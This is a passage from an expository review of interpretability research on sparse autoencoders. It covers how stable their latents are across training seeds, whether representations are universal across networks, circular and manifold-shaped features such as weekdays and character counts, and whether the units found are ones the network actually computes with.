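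Other SAE designs of the same size gave different figures on the same layer. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activation vectors that the SAE reconstructs.

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
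| Hierarchical Top-k (trained at several sparsity levels) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The more reproducible SAE designs tend to reconstruct less of the model's activations. The most stable latents also aren't necessarily the right units. Some of the work on atomic features in the last section found that many SAEs allow too few active latents and so learn mixtures of features. A mixture will still look stable if training with every seed produces the same one.

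More training doesn't remove the instability entirely. The unstable share fell early in training, then levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

#### What the unstable latents do

Unstable latents tend to respond to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appears in 39 percent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable latents, while "phrase" appears in 4 percent, compared with 32 percent. Unstable latents are also active less often, on 0.18 percent of tokens compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones.

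To compare the importance of stable and unstable latents, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted either some stable latents from the reconstruction or four times as many unstable ones. Four average unstable latents are active more often in total than one average stable latent, but deleting the stable latents did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the model's activations.

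So the latents that carry most of the useful signal are largely the ones that recur across runs. This roughly fits Peng and colleagues' theory, which predicts that SAEs recover the most common features first. It also follows from how SAEs learn. Training strongly pushes every run toward latents that remove a lot of error, but several rare latents may use the remaining space about equally well, so runs can differ in which of those they learn.

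#### A different set of axes in the same space

A latent that doesn't reappear may still belong to something that does. Suppose one SAE learns three latents with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2), \qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2).$$

The directions in each set are perpendicular and have length 1, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest similarity between a latent in one set and a latent in the other is ⅔, which is below the 0.7 threshold for a match. We would therefore report that the two SAEs share no latents, even though their latents span the same space.

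Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents accounted for other SAEs' unstable latents almost as well as for its own. The unstable latents also occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones.

They then built an artificial case with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation vector was the sum of eight features. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, and the latents matched them poorly.

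The 20 features were real by construction, so a feature's failure to recur doesn't prove it is absent. The uniqueness theorem offers no guarantee here, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the 20 by grouping examples in which a single unstable latent was active, so some information about the individual features remained.

The unstable latents in GPT-2 have an effective dimension of over 450, far more than a plane's two and 59 to 65 percent of the layer's 768 dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues claim only that shared subspaces are one cause of instability.

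Lim and colleagues found that latents with close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to recur. A latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours was the best single predictor of whether it would recur. They had expected crowded latents to be less stable, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to rotate the axes. A crowded latent might be more likely to match some nearby direction by luck, but matched latents in the most crowded tenth also had the highest correlation in activity, 0.95. Perhaps these regions hold important concepts that every run represents with several latents.

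#### The same test on a random network

To check whether SAEs would find stable latents in any network that processes text, Gerasimov and colleagues trained them on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents was much smaller than in the trained model at a wide range of similarity thresholds, and most latents were unstable. The stable latents in the trained model therefore depend on what it has learned, not only on the SAE, the architecture and the text. Latents from the random network could still get high scores for their automatic descriptions, so a plausible label cannot replace this test.

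### What it costs to make dictionaries agree

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. In Top-k SAEs for Pythia 70M, the share of live latents that recurred across three seeds under the strict encoder-and-decoder rule rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent.

With the penalty, about 90 percent of the latents collapsed during training. In Jedryszek and Crook's main comparison, the ordinary SAE had 16,384 live latents and the penalised one had 1,699. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would learn similar latents, but they didn't train one to check.

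They also tested steering by adding a latent's direction to the model's activations and checking whether the text changed in the expected way. The success rate rose from 6.3 to 13.0 percent, but they excluded 115 of the 300 latents they sampled from the penalised SAE because these had no valid description. If we count those as failures, the 13.0 percent falls to 8 percent.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the 16,384 most reproducible ones to initialize a new SAE, which they then trained briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, avoiding the usual loss of accuracy, but the method requires training several SAEs to produce one. The brief training also made some latents less reproducible, which hints that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

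Jedryszek and Crook describe a third approach, which trains several SAEs side by side and rewards them for learning similar latents. This may well be useful, but agreement between those SAEs is not independent evidence that the latents are real, because they were trained to agree.

### Comparing different networks

The universality hypothesis is that different networks learn the same features and connect them in similar ways. In 2016, before the hypothesis had this name, one group matched neurons between separately trained image networks to see whether they had learned the same representations, according to *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026). *Zoom In* later made universality one of its three claims. The best early example was curve detectors, which researchers kept finding in different vision networks.

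Curves may be an unusually favourable case. Almost any network that classifies photographs needs to detect them, and individual neurons can be dedicated to them. Language models look much less uniform at the level of neurons. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* cites a 2024 comparison of five separately trained GPT-2 models in which only 1 to 5 percent of neurons met the threshold for being universal. But if neurons are polysemantic, two models could share the same features but combine them differently in their neurons.

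In a well-controlled measurement, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scores each dimension of a vision model's representation by how well it recurs across 162 trained models.

| Representation | Average universality | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | 0.196 | 0.112 |
| Main directions of variation in the raw pixels | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Random noise | 0.030 | 0.014 |

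The pixels scored no better than noise, which suggests that universality doesn't arise only because all the models receive the same kind of input. If it only reflected the strongest patterns in the images, the pixels should have scored about as well as a trained model. The large standard deviation for trained models suggests that some dimensions are widely shared and others hardly at all.

Untrained networks provide a further control. Their universality differed significantly from that of trained networks and also seemed to be of a different kind. Trained models with higher universality tended to be better at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain involved in recognising objects (a correlation of 0.74), but untrained models showed almost no such relationship (0.06).

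Lim and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues (2024), who found similar spaces of SAE features in different language models, especially in the middle layers. Lim and colleagues' own comparison is more indirect. They trained a simple classifier on Pythia 70M to predict from six statistics, including crowding, which latents would recur when they retrained the SAE. It worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models as classifiers trained on those models. It worked less well on GPT-2, and only after they rescaled the statistics to suit that model. This shows that reproducible latents have similar statistical properties in different models, but not that the models share those latents.

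Some researchers have compared models without using SAEs. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) computes a number for each token and attention head, then draws a map that places tokens with similar numbers close together. Four small language models trained with different seeds produced very similar maps. The maps also had smaller differences, which the researchers did not explain, and similarity in overall shape is only weak evidence that individual units recur.

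#### How similar is similar enough?

Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, the claim that particular features, circuits and attention patterns recur, from strong universality, the claim that whole representations converge towards a shared form. They find the weak claim better supported. Researchers usually argue for the strong claim by measuring how similar representations are overall, and recent studies have found those results fragile.

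One strong version of this claim is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality. According to Lim and colleagues, Gröger and colleagues (2026) re-examined the hypothesis and found that most of the apparent convergence in overall similarity disappeared once they calibrated the measures. Local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs each network treats as most alike, still matched across networks. Two networks might therefore both place poodles near terriers but differ in how far they place dogs from cars.

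Whether two networks agree can also depend on how a researcher describes them. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained on the same modular addition problems learned completely different circuits. This was a problem for the universality hypothesis, since the task is tiny and has one right answer. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports that these networks learn representations with equivalent geometry and topology, so they may be more alike than they looked. The paper claims only that the hypothesis could still be true. If networks agree only under a more abstract comparison, they may share the overall shape of their representations, and we can't tell from the shape alone how to divide a representation into units.

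### One definition applied to many networks

Hu and colleagues define "fundamental representational units", or atoms, as distinguishable units whose sparse sums form a network's representations. They apply this definition to every network and examine how well different candidates satisfy it.

They score candidates on two criteria. *Fidelity* is the share of variance that the units reconstruct. *Stability* measures how nearly the units satisfy the condition on overlap from earlier, $\mu < 1/(2K-1)$. Real units rarely satisfy it without exception, so Hu and colleagues find the largest fraction $q$ for which

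$$\mu_q < \frac{1}{2K_q-1},$$

where a share $q$ of all pairs of units overlap by at most $\mu_q$, and a share $q$ of inputs need at most $K_q$ units. A perfect set of atoms would score 100 percent on both criteria.

Neurons generally have high fidelity, since they are the coordinates of the representation, but low stability. Public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 improve on the neurons' stability to varying degrees and usually lose fidelity. Hu and colleagues also trained their own SAEs, including a new type, BiJumpReLU, that lets latents take negative values as well as positive ones. These are the average scores across six layers of the smaller Gemma 2 model, on text from Wikipedia:

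| Units | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Public SAE (65,000 latents) | 75.5% | 67.4% |
| ReLU SAE | 75.5% | 85.6% |
| Top-k SAE, 50 active | 88.7% | 39.3% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| BiJumpReLU SAE | 97.3% | 99.8% |

BiJumpReLU had the best average on both criteria in all eight combinations of model and dataset, which included two image generators. Across models and SAE types, higher stability was correlated with units responding more consistently to one thing (rank correlation 0.71).

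The stability score depends heavily on how many units are active. With 50 active, the limit on overlap is 1/99, or about 0.01, and the score is the share of pairs below that limit. Random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would score about 37 percent in ordinary geometry, barely less than the Top-k SAE's score. If only one unit were active at a time, the limit would be 1, and almost any set of distinct directions would pass. An SAE can therefore raise its stability score by using fewer latents per input, whether or not they are the right ones.

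A high score also doesn't mean that the units recur. Hu and colleagues don't match the units of one network with those of another, and two networks could both score 99 percent with entirely different units.

### What agreement between networks can prove

If two separately trained networks have the same units, both might have learned them because these units are a good way to represent the world, but there are other explanations.

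*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) gathers several explanations for why networks form similar representations, drawn from research on simplified networks. One is the law of large numbers. In a very wide layer with random weights, each neuron gives a noisy estimate of how similar two inputs are, but the average over thousands of neurons is nearly the same in every such network. Two untrained networks can therefore agree on which inputs are similar even if none of their neurons match. Another explanation is that training can favour certain solutions. Researchers have proved that the usual training method pushes deep networks without activation functions towards the same representation.

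In more realistic networks, the evidence suggests that similarities come from structure in the data. Networks develop similar representations even when they learn from different collections of photographs, or when one learns from images and another from text. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* concludes that people who study networks may ultimately be studying the data. If so, an explanation of one model is more likely to apply to the next, as long as the data stay similar. Recurrence would be less helpful for deciding whether a unit is part of the network's own computation, because two networks could both contain a pattern from their shared data that neither uses much.

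Agreement can also come from the method of analysis. One group matched SAE latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using a public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the team behind the collection that every SAE in it had started from the same random seed, so part of the agreement may have been there before training began. Most of the seed studies above also train every SAE on the same data in the same order, which probably makes their latents easier to match.

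A subtler influence is the demand for short descriptions. Peng and colleagues compare an SAE to someone who must describe daily life with a limited vocabulary. If she always sees a tree beside a sidewalk, she might invent the word "sidewalktree", but she would regret it when she first saw a tree without a sidewalk. They think this pressure helps to explain why nearly all human languages have words for "river", "red" and "knee". If they are right, SAEs trained on two networks might agree partly because both have to describe the same texts briefly. Their agreement would then be evidence about the texts and about efficient description, and only indirect evidence about how either network computes.

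Controls can separate some of these explanations. Networks with random weights test whether architecture and input are enough to produce the recurrence, raw pixels test the input alone, and new seeds test whether the result depends on a particular training run. The vision study and the GPT-2 study passed the controls they used, so learning contributes to the recurrence they measured. Those controls cannot rule out the possibility that trained networks share a mixture of features because their data contain the same mixture.

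Differences between runs or models are also hard to interpret. One network may have memorised a fact that was missing from another's training data, and its unit for that fact would be real even if no other network had it. Two SAEs may also learn different latents for the same feature, particularly if the feature takes up several dimensions and has no preferred axes.

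## Whether a feature is always a single direction

If a feature took up two dimensions, an SAE would have to divide it among several latents, because each latent has only one direction. Researchers designed SAEs this way because they expected features to be directions. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* sets out the simplest picture, in which an activation vector is a weighted sum of these directions and the next layer can read off each feature's strength in one step. This picture works well for a property that is present to some degree, such as whether a text is in Arabic. It works less well for the days of the week, because putting them in order along a line places Sunday and Monday at opposite ends, although they are neighbours.

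### Features that don't split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a way to tell a two-dimensional feature from two ordinary ones. They define a feature as a function that assigns a short list of numbers to every input on which it is active. They then allow any rotation and shift of these numbers, and divide the result into two parts, $a$ and $b$. The feature is *reducible* if some rotation and shift satisfies at least one of two conditions:

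- The parts are statistically independent, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$.
- The data are a mixture of two groups that don't overlap, and in one group $b$ is always zero.

A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. Engels and colleagues give the latitude and longitude of a place as an example of independent parts. Their example of parts that never occur together is the breed of a dog, with a separate coordinate for each breed, because a poodle isn't also a terrier.

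Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly over a square. The horizontal and vertical positions are independent, so the feature splits into two one-dimensional features. If the values form a cross instead, each point lies on one axis or the other, and the feature is reducible by the second condition.

A feature whose values are spread evenly around a circle, at $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, is irreducible. The two coordinates are dependent, because if the first is 0, the second must be 1 or −1, and if the first is 1, the second must be 0. Rotation doesn't remove this dependence, because a rotated circle is the same circle. The second condition, that a share of the data lie on a straight line, also fails. A line meets a circle in at most two points, and two points have zero probability when the values are spread evenly around it.

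Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores to measure how close a feature comes. One is the lowest mutual information between the feature's parts across all rotations. The other is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line.

The definition has some odd consequences. A Gaussian cloud always counts as reducible, but if it varies equally in every direction, neither this definition nor Olah's determines its parts. Because the definition allows rotation but not stretching, two independent non-Gaussian features whose directions meet at 60 degrees would count as one irreducible feature. Engels and colleagues avoid this by assuming that separate features are almost perpendicular.

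### Circles of days and months

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features using SAEs for the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They expected an SAE to cover a two-dimensional feature with many latents that point in similar directions, so they grouped latents by direction and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group arranged the days of the week in a circle in calendar order. Another did the same for the months, and a third for the years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two scores. Engels and colleagues don't know whether the other high-scoring groups are features they failed to interpret.

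They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly completed 31 of the 49 prompts about days and 125 of the 144 about months. Llama 3 8B correctly completed 29 and 143, respectively. GPT-2 did little better than guessing, even though it has the circles.

For the two better models, they found a plane in which the activations for the named day form a circle. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. In "Two days from Monday", for example, moving Monday to Thursday's position should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday. They measured the effect by comparing the model's scores for the two answers. In early layers, changing the position on the circle alone had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation vector with one from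 a prompt about the other day.

A plane that came from a group of SAE latents worked nearly as well as one fitted using the correct days. In layer 8 of Mistral, the SAE plane put the new answer ahead by 2.01 points on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. When applied to layer 6 instead, the SAE plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted plane gave none.

These experiments are good evidence that the plane carries information the models use for this task, but they don't show that the plane holds one feature rather than two. Moving a point around a circle changes two coordinates together, and this intervention would also work if each coordinate were a separate feature.

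### Addition and scaling without a single direction

The work on circles led Olah, in Anthropic's July 2024 update, to restate linear representation in terms of addition and scaling, without requiring features to be one-dimensional. *Toy Models of Superposition* had included that requirement by calling a representation linear if "features correspond to directions in activation space".

His reason is practical. Most interpretability work can adapt with little change if some features have several dimensions, but if features don't add and scale, basic questions such as how to think about a weight become open again.

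Scaling limits the shape that a feature can have. If $u(\theta)$ is the vector for position $\theta$ on a circle, then the feature at strength $r$ is

$$r\,u(\theta).$$

For a fixed $\theta$, these points form a ray from the origin. Moving out along the ray makes the feature stronger, and turning to another ray changes what the feature means. The whole feature is a curve or surface of such rays, which researchers call a feature manifold. The circles in GPT-2 roughly fit this description, because their activations vary most in intensity, which sets the radius of the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore think a cone describes the shape better.

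Each ray has a fixed meaning and acts like an ordinary one-dimensional feature. This explains why a linear probe for "Tuesday" can succeed even if "Tuesday" is only one position on a larger feature. But no ray is special, so if we counted rays as features, a single circle would contain infinitely many.

We could also describe the same circle as a set of one-dimensional features that tend to occur together. Olah suggests choosing between the descriptions by checking what the model represents between the known points. If it places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for one continuous feature. Engels and colleagues had tried something similar with phrases such as "very late on Monday". In Mistral, late times moved the activation towards the next day and early times moved it towards the previous one.

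#### Seven days with nothing in between

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated this test in more detail in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model a clock time and a day, and again the time moved the activation slightly around the circle. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, so midnight should lie more than 20 degrees from the day on either side. No clock time moved the activation more than 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by a similar amount.

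The model represents time of day mostly outside the weekday plane. When Gupta and colleagues moved the representation of "Wednesday" halfway to that of a neighbouring day in a sentence about a train, the predicted departure time changed by about a minute. An equally large shift outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

They also moved the activation around the circle in equal steps in an early layer. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. When a prompt was uncertain between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed near one day's ray rather than settling between the two, but it moved towards the centre, ending up 21 to 27 percent closer when the two days were equally likely. We would expect this from Olah's scaling rule if less confidence makes a day's representation weaker.

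The weekday circle mostly fails Olah's test. It may be an unusually hard case, because there are only seven weekdays and the model's scores for weekday words explain part of the step-like pattern. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether continuous concepts such as colour behave differently. Their result also weakens the claim that the circle is irreducible. If the days were exactly seven equally common points, a line through two of them would contain 29 percent of the data, so the circle would strictly speaking be a mixture.

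#### A circle made of twelve directions

The months might form a circle even if each month is a separate one-dimensional feature. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress lists of which words appear in a passage. Each of the 10,000 words was a known feature. The directions for the twelve months still formed a circle in calendar order, and a linear readout recovered each month almost perfectly.

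The circle of months came from the text, where January appears with February more often than with August. A network with little room can reduce its errors by giving overlapping directions to words that often appear together. When Prieto and colleagues gave the network more room, the directions for the months moved closer to right angles with each other and the circle disappeared.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. We can see why this produces a circle. Let $g(i-j)$ be how often months $i$ and $j$ occur together, counting December and January as neighbours. Then, for some constant $\lambda$,

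$$\sum_{j=1}^{12} g(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12} = \lambda\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12},$$

and the same holds for the sine with the same $\lambda$. The cosine and sine are therefore equally strong patterns in the data. If a method keeps just these two, it places month $j$ at $(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12}, \sin\frac{2\pi j}{12})$, its position on a clock face.

We therefore can't tell from a plot of a circle whether it shows one feature or twelve. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how often the items occur together. Small networks that learn to add numbers modulo a fixed number also form circles, although nothing in their training data would place any two numbers close together. These networks learn sines and cosines because the task requires them.

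### Counting the characters in a line

The number of characters in a line is a better candidate for a continuous feature. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to keep track of how many characters are in the current line, work out the width from earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit. It receives only tokens, so it can't see the text's layout.

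Gurnee and colleagues first looked at the latents of a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers. They found ten that respond to the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. For most counts, two latents are active.

They then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variance. The directions of the ten latents are spread along this curve, and blending neighbouring latents reproduces all 150 points quite accurately. We can therefore describe the count either by which latents are active and how strongly, or by a position on the curve.

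Replacing the activation in those six dimensions with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions harmed its predictions of line breaks but left its other predictions largely intact.

#### Why one direction isn't enough

A single direction predicts the count very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the model doesn't store the count along a single line. A successful linear probe therefore doesn't prove that a feature is one-dimensional. One of the two reasons Gurnee and colleagues give for the extra dimensions is precision. To keep 150 counts apart on a single ray, the model would need some vectors to be far longer than others, while a curve can separate them with vectors of similar length.

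The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the width of the line. An attention head does this by multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose both quantities lie on a circle and each character is a turn of 2 degrees. If the head first turns the count $i$ by 10 degrees, its product with the width $k$ is

$$\cos\big(2i + 10 - 2k\big)^\circ,$$

which is highest when $k - i = 5$. The head therefore responds most strongly with five characters left, whether the line is 50 or 100 characters wide. If each quantity were a single number, the head could only multiply them. A count of 45 in a line of 50 would give 2,250, while a count of 30 in a line of 100 would give 3,000, even though that line has 70 characters left.

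The real curves are more complicated, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way. Before one of these heads acts, the similarity between the directions for count and width never exceeds about 0.25. The head turns the curve so that a count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left.

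#### What each description explains

The latents helped Gurnee and colleagues find the mechanism without having to guess that the model counts characters. When they traced which latents influenced a particular line break, they found some for position and line width. The trace also shows that, for that prompt, the model used position and width to compute the space left, then used that to determine whether to break the line.

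The curve explains why those connections work for every width, whereas a list of connections between separate latents would hide that one rotation accounts for many of them. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of interpreting these pieces a "complexity tax". But they could draw the curve only because they knew which quantity to measure, and they expect finding such a curve to be much harder for concepts that are not easy to put on a scale.

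### How dictionaries cover a curve

Even a perfect circle doesn't have a natural number of latents. Suppose $n$ latents with directions of length 1 are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and the SAE rebuilds each point exactly from its two nearest latents. Their average total activation is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}.$$

| Latents on the circle | Average total activation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 |
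| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.01 |

Every added latent lowers the sparsity penalty, although the reductions soon become tiny. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a circular feature, the loss kept falling until the SAEs had dozens of latents. Olah's scaling rule requires features to vary in intensity as well, and when the team used artificial features that did, the SAEs stopped adding latents early.

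Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish several ways an SAE can represent a curve. It can *capture* the curve by using the same small group of latents at every point. It can also *shatter* the curve, with each latent covering its own section, or *dilute* it among many overlapping latents. In tests with artificial curves, changing how many latents could be active was enough to switch an SAE between these outcomes.

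They then trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and looked at curves for concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. If the SAEs had captured these curves, a few latents would have been enough to reconstruct them. Instead, the reconstructions kept improving as many more latents were added, which suggests dilution. Shi and colleagues add that the plots showing these curves come from prompts with a fixed template at one layer, so the plots motivate the interpretation but don't establish that the theory's assumptions hold.

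Many of the latents for years respond to the last digit, so they are active for every tenth year, while others carry information about the decade. Perhaps the years are partly a combination of two simpler features, and the smooth curve is only one way to plot them.

Bhalla and colleagues also tested ways to identify which latents belong to the same curve. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, separated the curves poorly. Grouping them by whether they tend to be active together or exclude each other worked better. This comparison used only three latents for each of three concepts, but the second method also found a previously unknown group that tracks imprecision in scientific measurements.

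They conclude that interpretability should treat whole geometric objects as its basic units. This would also help explain why SAEs with different seeds learn different latents, since there are many ways to divide the same curve. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) takes a similar approach without an SAE. It divides the activation space into regions, gives each region a few directions of its own, and treats the resulting subspaces as the units.

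### What is left to count

The number of features Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to represent the character count depends on how we choose to describe the activity. We could count one feature for the curve, six for its dimensions, ten for the latents, or 150 for the character counts that Gurnee and colleagues measured.

Engels and colleagues revise the superposition hypothesis so that an activation vector is a sum of irreducible features, each with one or more dimensions. They expect different features to be independent of each other, but not the dimensions within a feature. The ten latents for character count can't vary independently, because a line can't have both 40 and 120 characters. The count as a whole can change while the next word stays the same. Late in the model, the space left in the line and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so the model can change either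 one without disturbing the other. Olah has often described features as directions, but the definition he preferred in his June 2022 note required only that they be independent units. The count fits that definition better than any of its ten latents.

Independence also distinguishes cases that look identical in a plot. In the word lists of Prieto and colleagues, a passage can mention January with or without August, so the months are twelve units even though they form a circle in the plot. A word that names a day can name only one, so the day of the week is more like a single unit with seven possible values, even if the model represents nothing in between.

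## Whether networks compute with the units that methods find

The character count is a unit of both Claude 3.5 Haiku's activity and its computation, because later attention heads use it. But a dictionary may accurately describe a layer's activity in terms of units that no later layer uses.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes this worry more precise. Features of the activations are the units that give the shortest description of a layer's activity. Features of the model are the units that make the network's causal graph simplest, with the fewest connections between units in different layers. According to the essay, methods that decompose one layer in isolation, including SAEs, are likely to find features of the activations that aren't features of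 the model.

Methods can find units that a network doesn't compute with, partly because activations carry over patterns from the data. Suppose a network adds two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and $y$ always equals $x^2$ in its data. The activations then lie on a curve, and an SAE could learn latents for short stretches of it. But the network doesn't use the curve and would add any other pair of numbers in the same way.

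Another reason is that a computation may need several neurons, even if later layers only use their combined result. For example, three ReLU neurons can square the whole numbers from 0 to 3:

$$x^2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2).$$

For the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, the neurons' activations are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1). The next layer takes the dot product of these activations with (1, 2, 2) and gets 0, 1, 4 and 9. But if the four inputs are equally common, the activations vary most along a direction about 36 degrees from (1, 2, 2). An SAE could also give each non-zero input its own latent. Both descriptions fit the activations, and we have to look at the next layer's weights to see that it uses the direction (1, 2, 2).

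That is easy when the next layer reads a single direction. In the essay's example, a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions, each using ten neurons. Each function takes up a ten-dimensional space that overlaps with others, and only one direction in each space may matter.

Some readers of the essay replied that an SAE is still useful if it finds "red square" when the model uses "red" and "square", because we learn which human concepts the model represents. The authors answered that the same defence applies to neurons. Neurons describe the activations perfectly, and every feature is some combination of them, so the whole task is to work out which combinations the model uses. They conceded that their argument isn't decisive, which is why they put "may be" in the title.

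#### Why predicting the next layer is not enough

The essay suggests using information from more than one layer. A transcoder, for instance, resembles an SAE but learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, instead of reconstructing the vector it is given. One reader objected that transcoders would often make the same mistakes, and the authors agreed.

The eggs and cubes show how this can happen. Suppose a layer doubles the colour number and leaves the shape number alone, so a blue egg at (1, 1) becomes (2, 1). A transcoder with one latent for each of the four objects can reproduce this exactly with one active latent per input, while a transcoder with latents for colours and shapes needs two. But for a pale blue egg at (0.5, 1), the layer returns (1, 1), while the object transcoder returns (1.5, 0.75) if it can use only its most active latent. The object transcoder matched the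 layer on familiar inputs but computed the outputs differently, so its latents were not the layer's units.

### Testing what a latent does

Researchers can check whether the network uses a latent by intervening on it. If a latent has strength $z$ and direction $d$, ablating it changes the activation vector $h$ to $h - zd$, and steering with it changes $h$ to $h + \alpha d$ for a chosen $\alpha$. Researchers can also read the latent's connections without running the network, by multiplying $d$ by the weights of later layers.

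An effect doesn't prove that the latent is a unit. If a later neuron has weights $w$, its connection to a mixture of "car" and "cat" is

$$w\cdot(c+k) = w\cdot c + w\cdot k,$$

so the mixture can affect the neuron through either ingredient. Interventions can also mislead in a subtler way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024) shows that changing part of a representation can have the intended effect on behaviour without revealing how the network normally produces that behaviour.

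For example, suppose an activation vector is (1, 1, 0) when a property is present and (−1, −1, 0) when it is absent. Later layers use the first coordinate and ignore the second. They would also respond to the third, but it is always 0. If we replace the first vector's component along (0, 1, 1) with the second vector's, we get (1, 0, −1). The output may change as we hoped, but only because the third coordinate is now nonzero, which never happens when the network runs normally.

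#### Predicting effects from the weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used weights to predict what latents do, then tested those predictions by ablation. They studied public SAEs for two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. To predict which tokens a latent makes more likely, they multiplied its decoder direction by the weights that produce the model's output scores. They called a latent "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens were similar in both spelling and embedding, and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens.

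About a quarter of the Gemma latents passed, averaged over layers. This share depends on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer. In Llama, almost no latents passed in early layers, but over half passed in the last layer. Liu and Deng compared the encoder weights with the token embeddings and found that early Llama latents instead tended to respond to particular input tokens.

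They then ablated up to 100 semantic latents per layer in the larger Gemma model and Llama. As controls, they ablated non-semantic latents with directions of similar length that were active at the same position. Removing the semantic latent had a larger effect on the score of its predicted token in 88 to 100 percent of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

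Other latents mainly affected attention. Judging by the next layer's weights, some had directions that would make an attention head focus on just a few other latents. Across the sets of tests, removing a latent with such a direction changed the head's attention at that position by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a matched control.

These results are good evidence that later weights respond predictably to many latents. But the controls were latents without the connection under test. Liu and Deng didn't compare the latents with mixtures of latents, which could also have strong and predictable effects.

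### Two latents for green

Labels based on the text that activates a latent can miss differences that its connections reveal. In May 2026, Anthropic described two latents that are active when a model reads "What is the color of grass?" Both seem to stand for green, judging by the text that activates them and the words they make more likely. Suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other has no effect.

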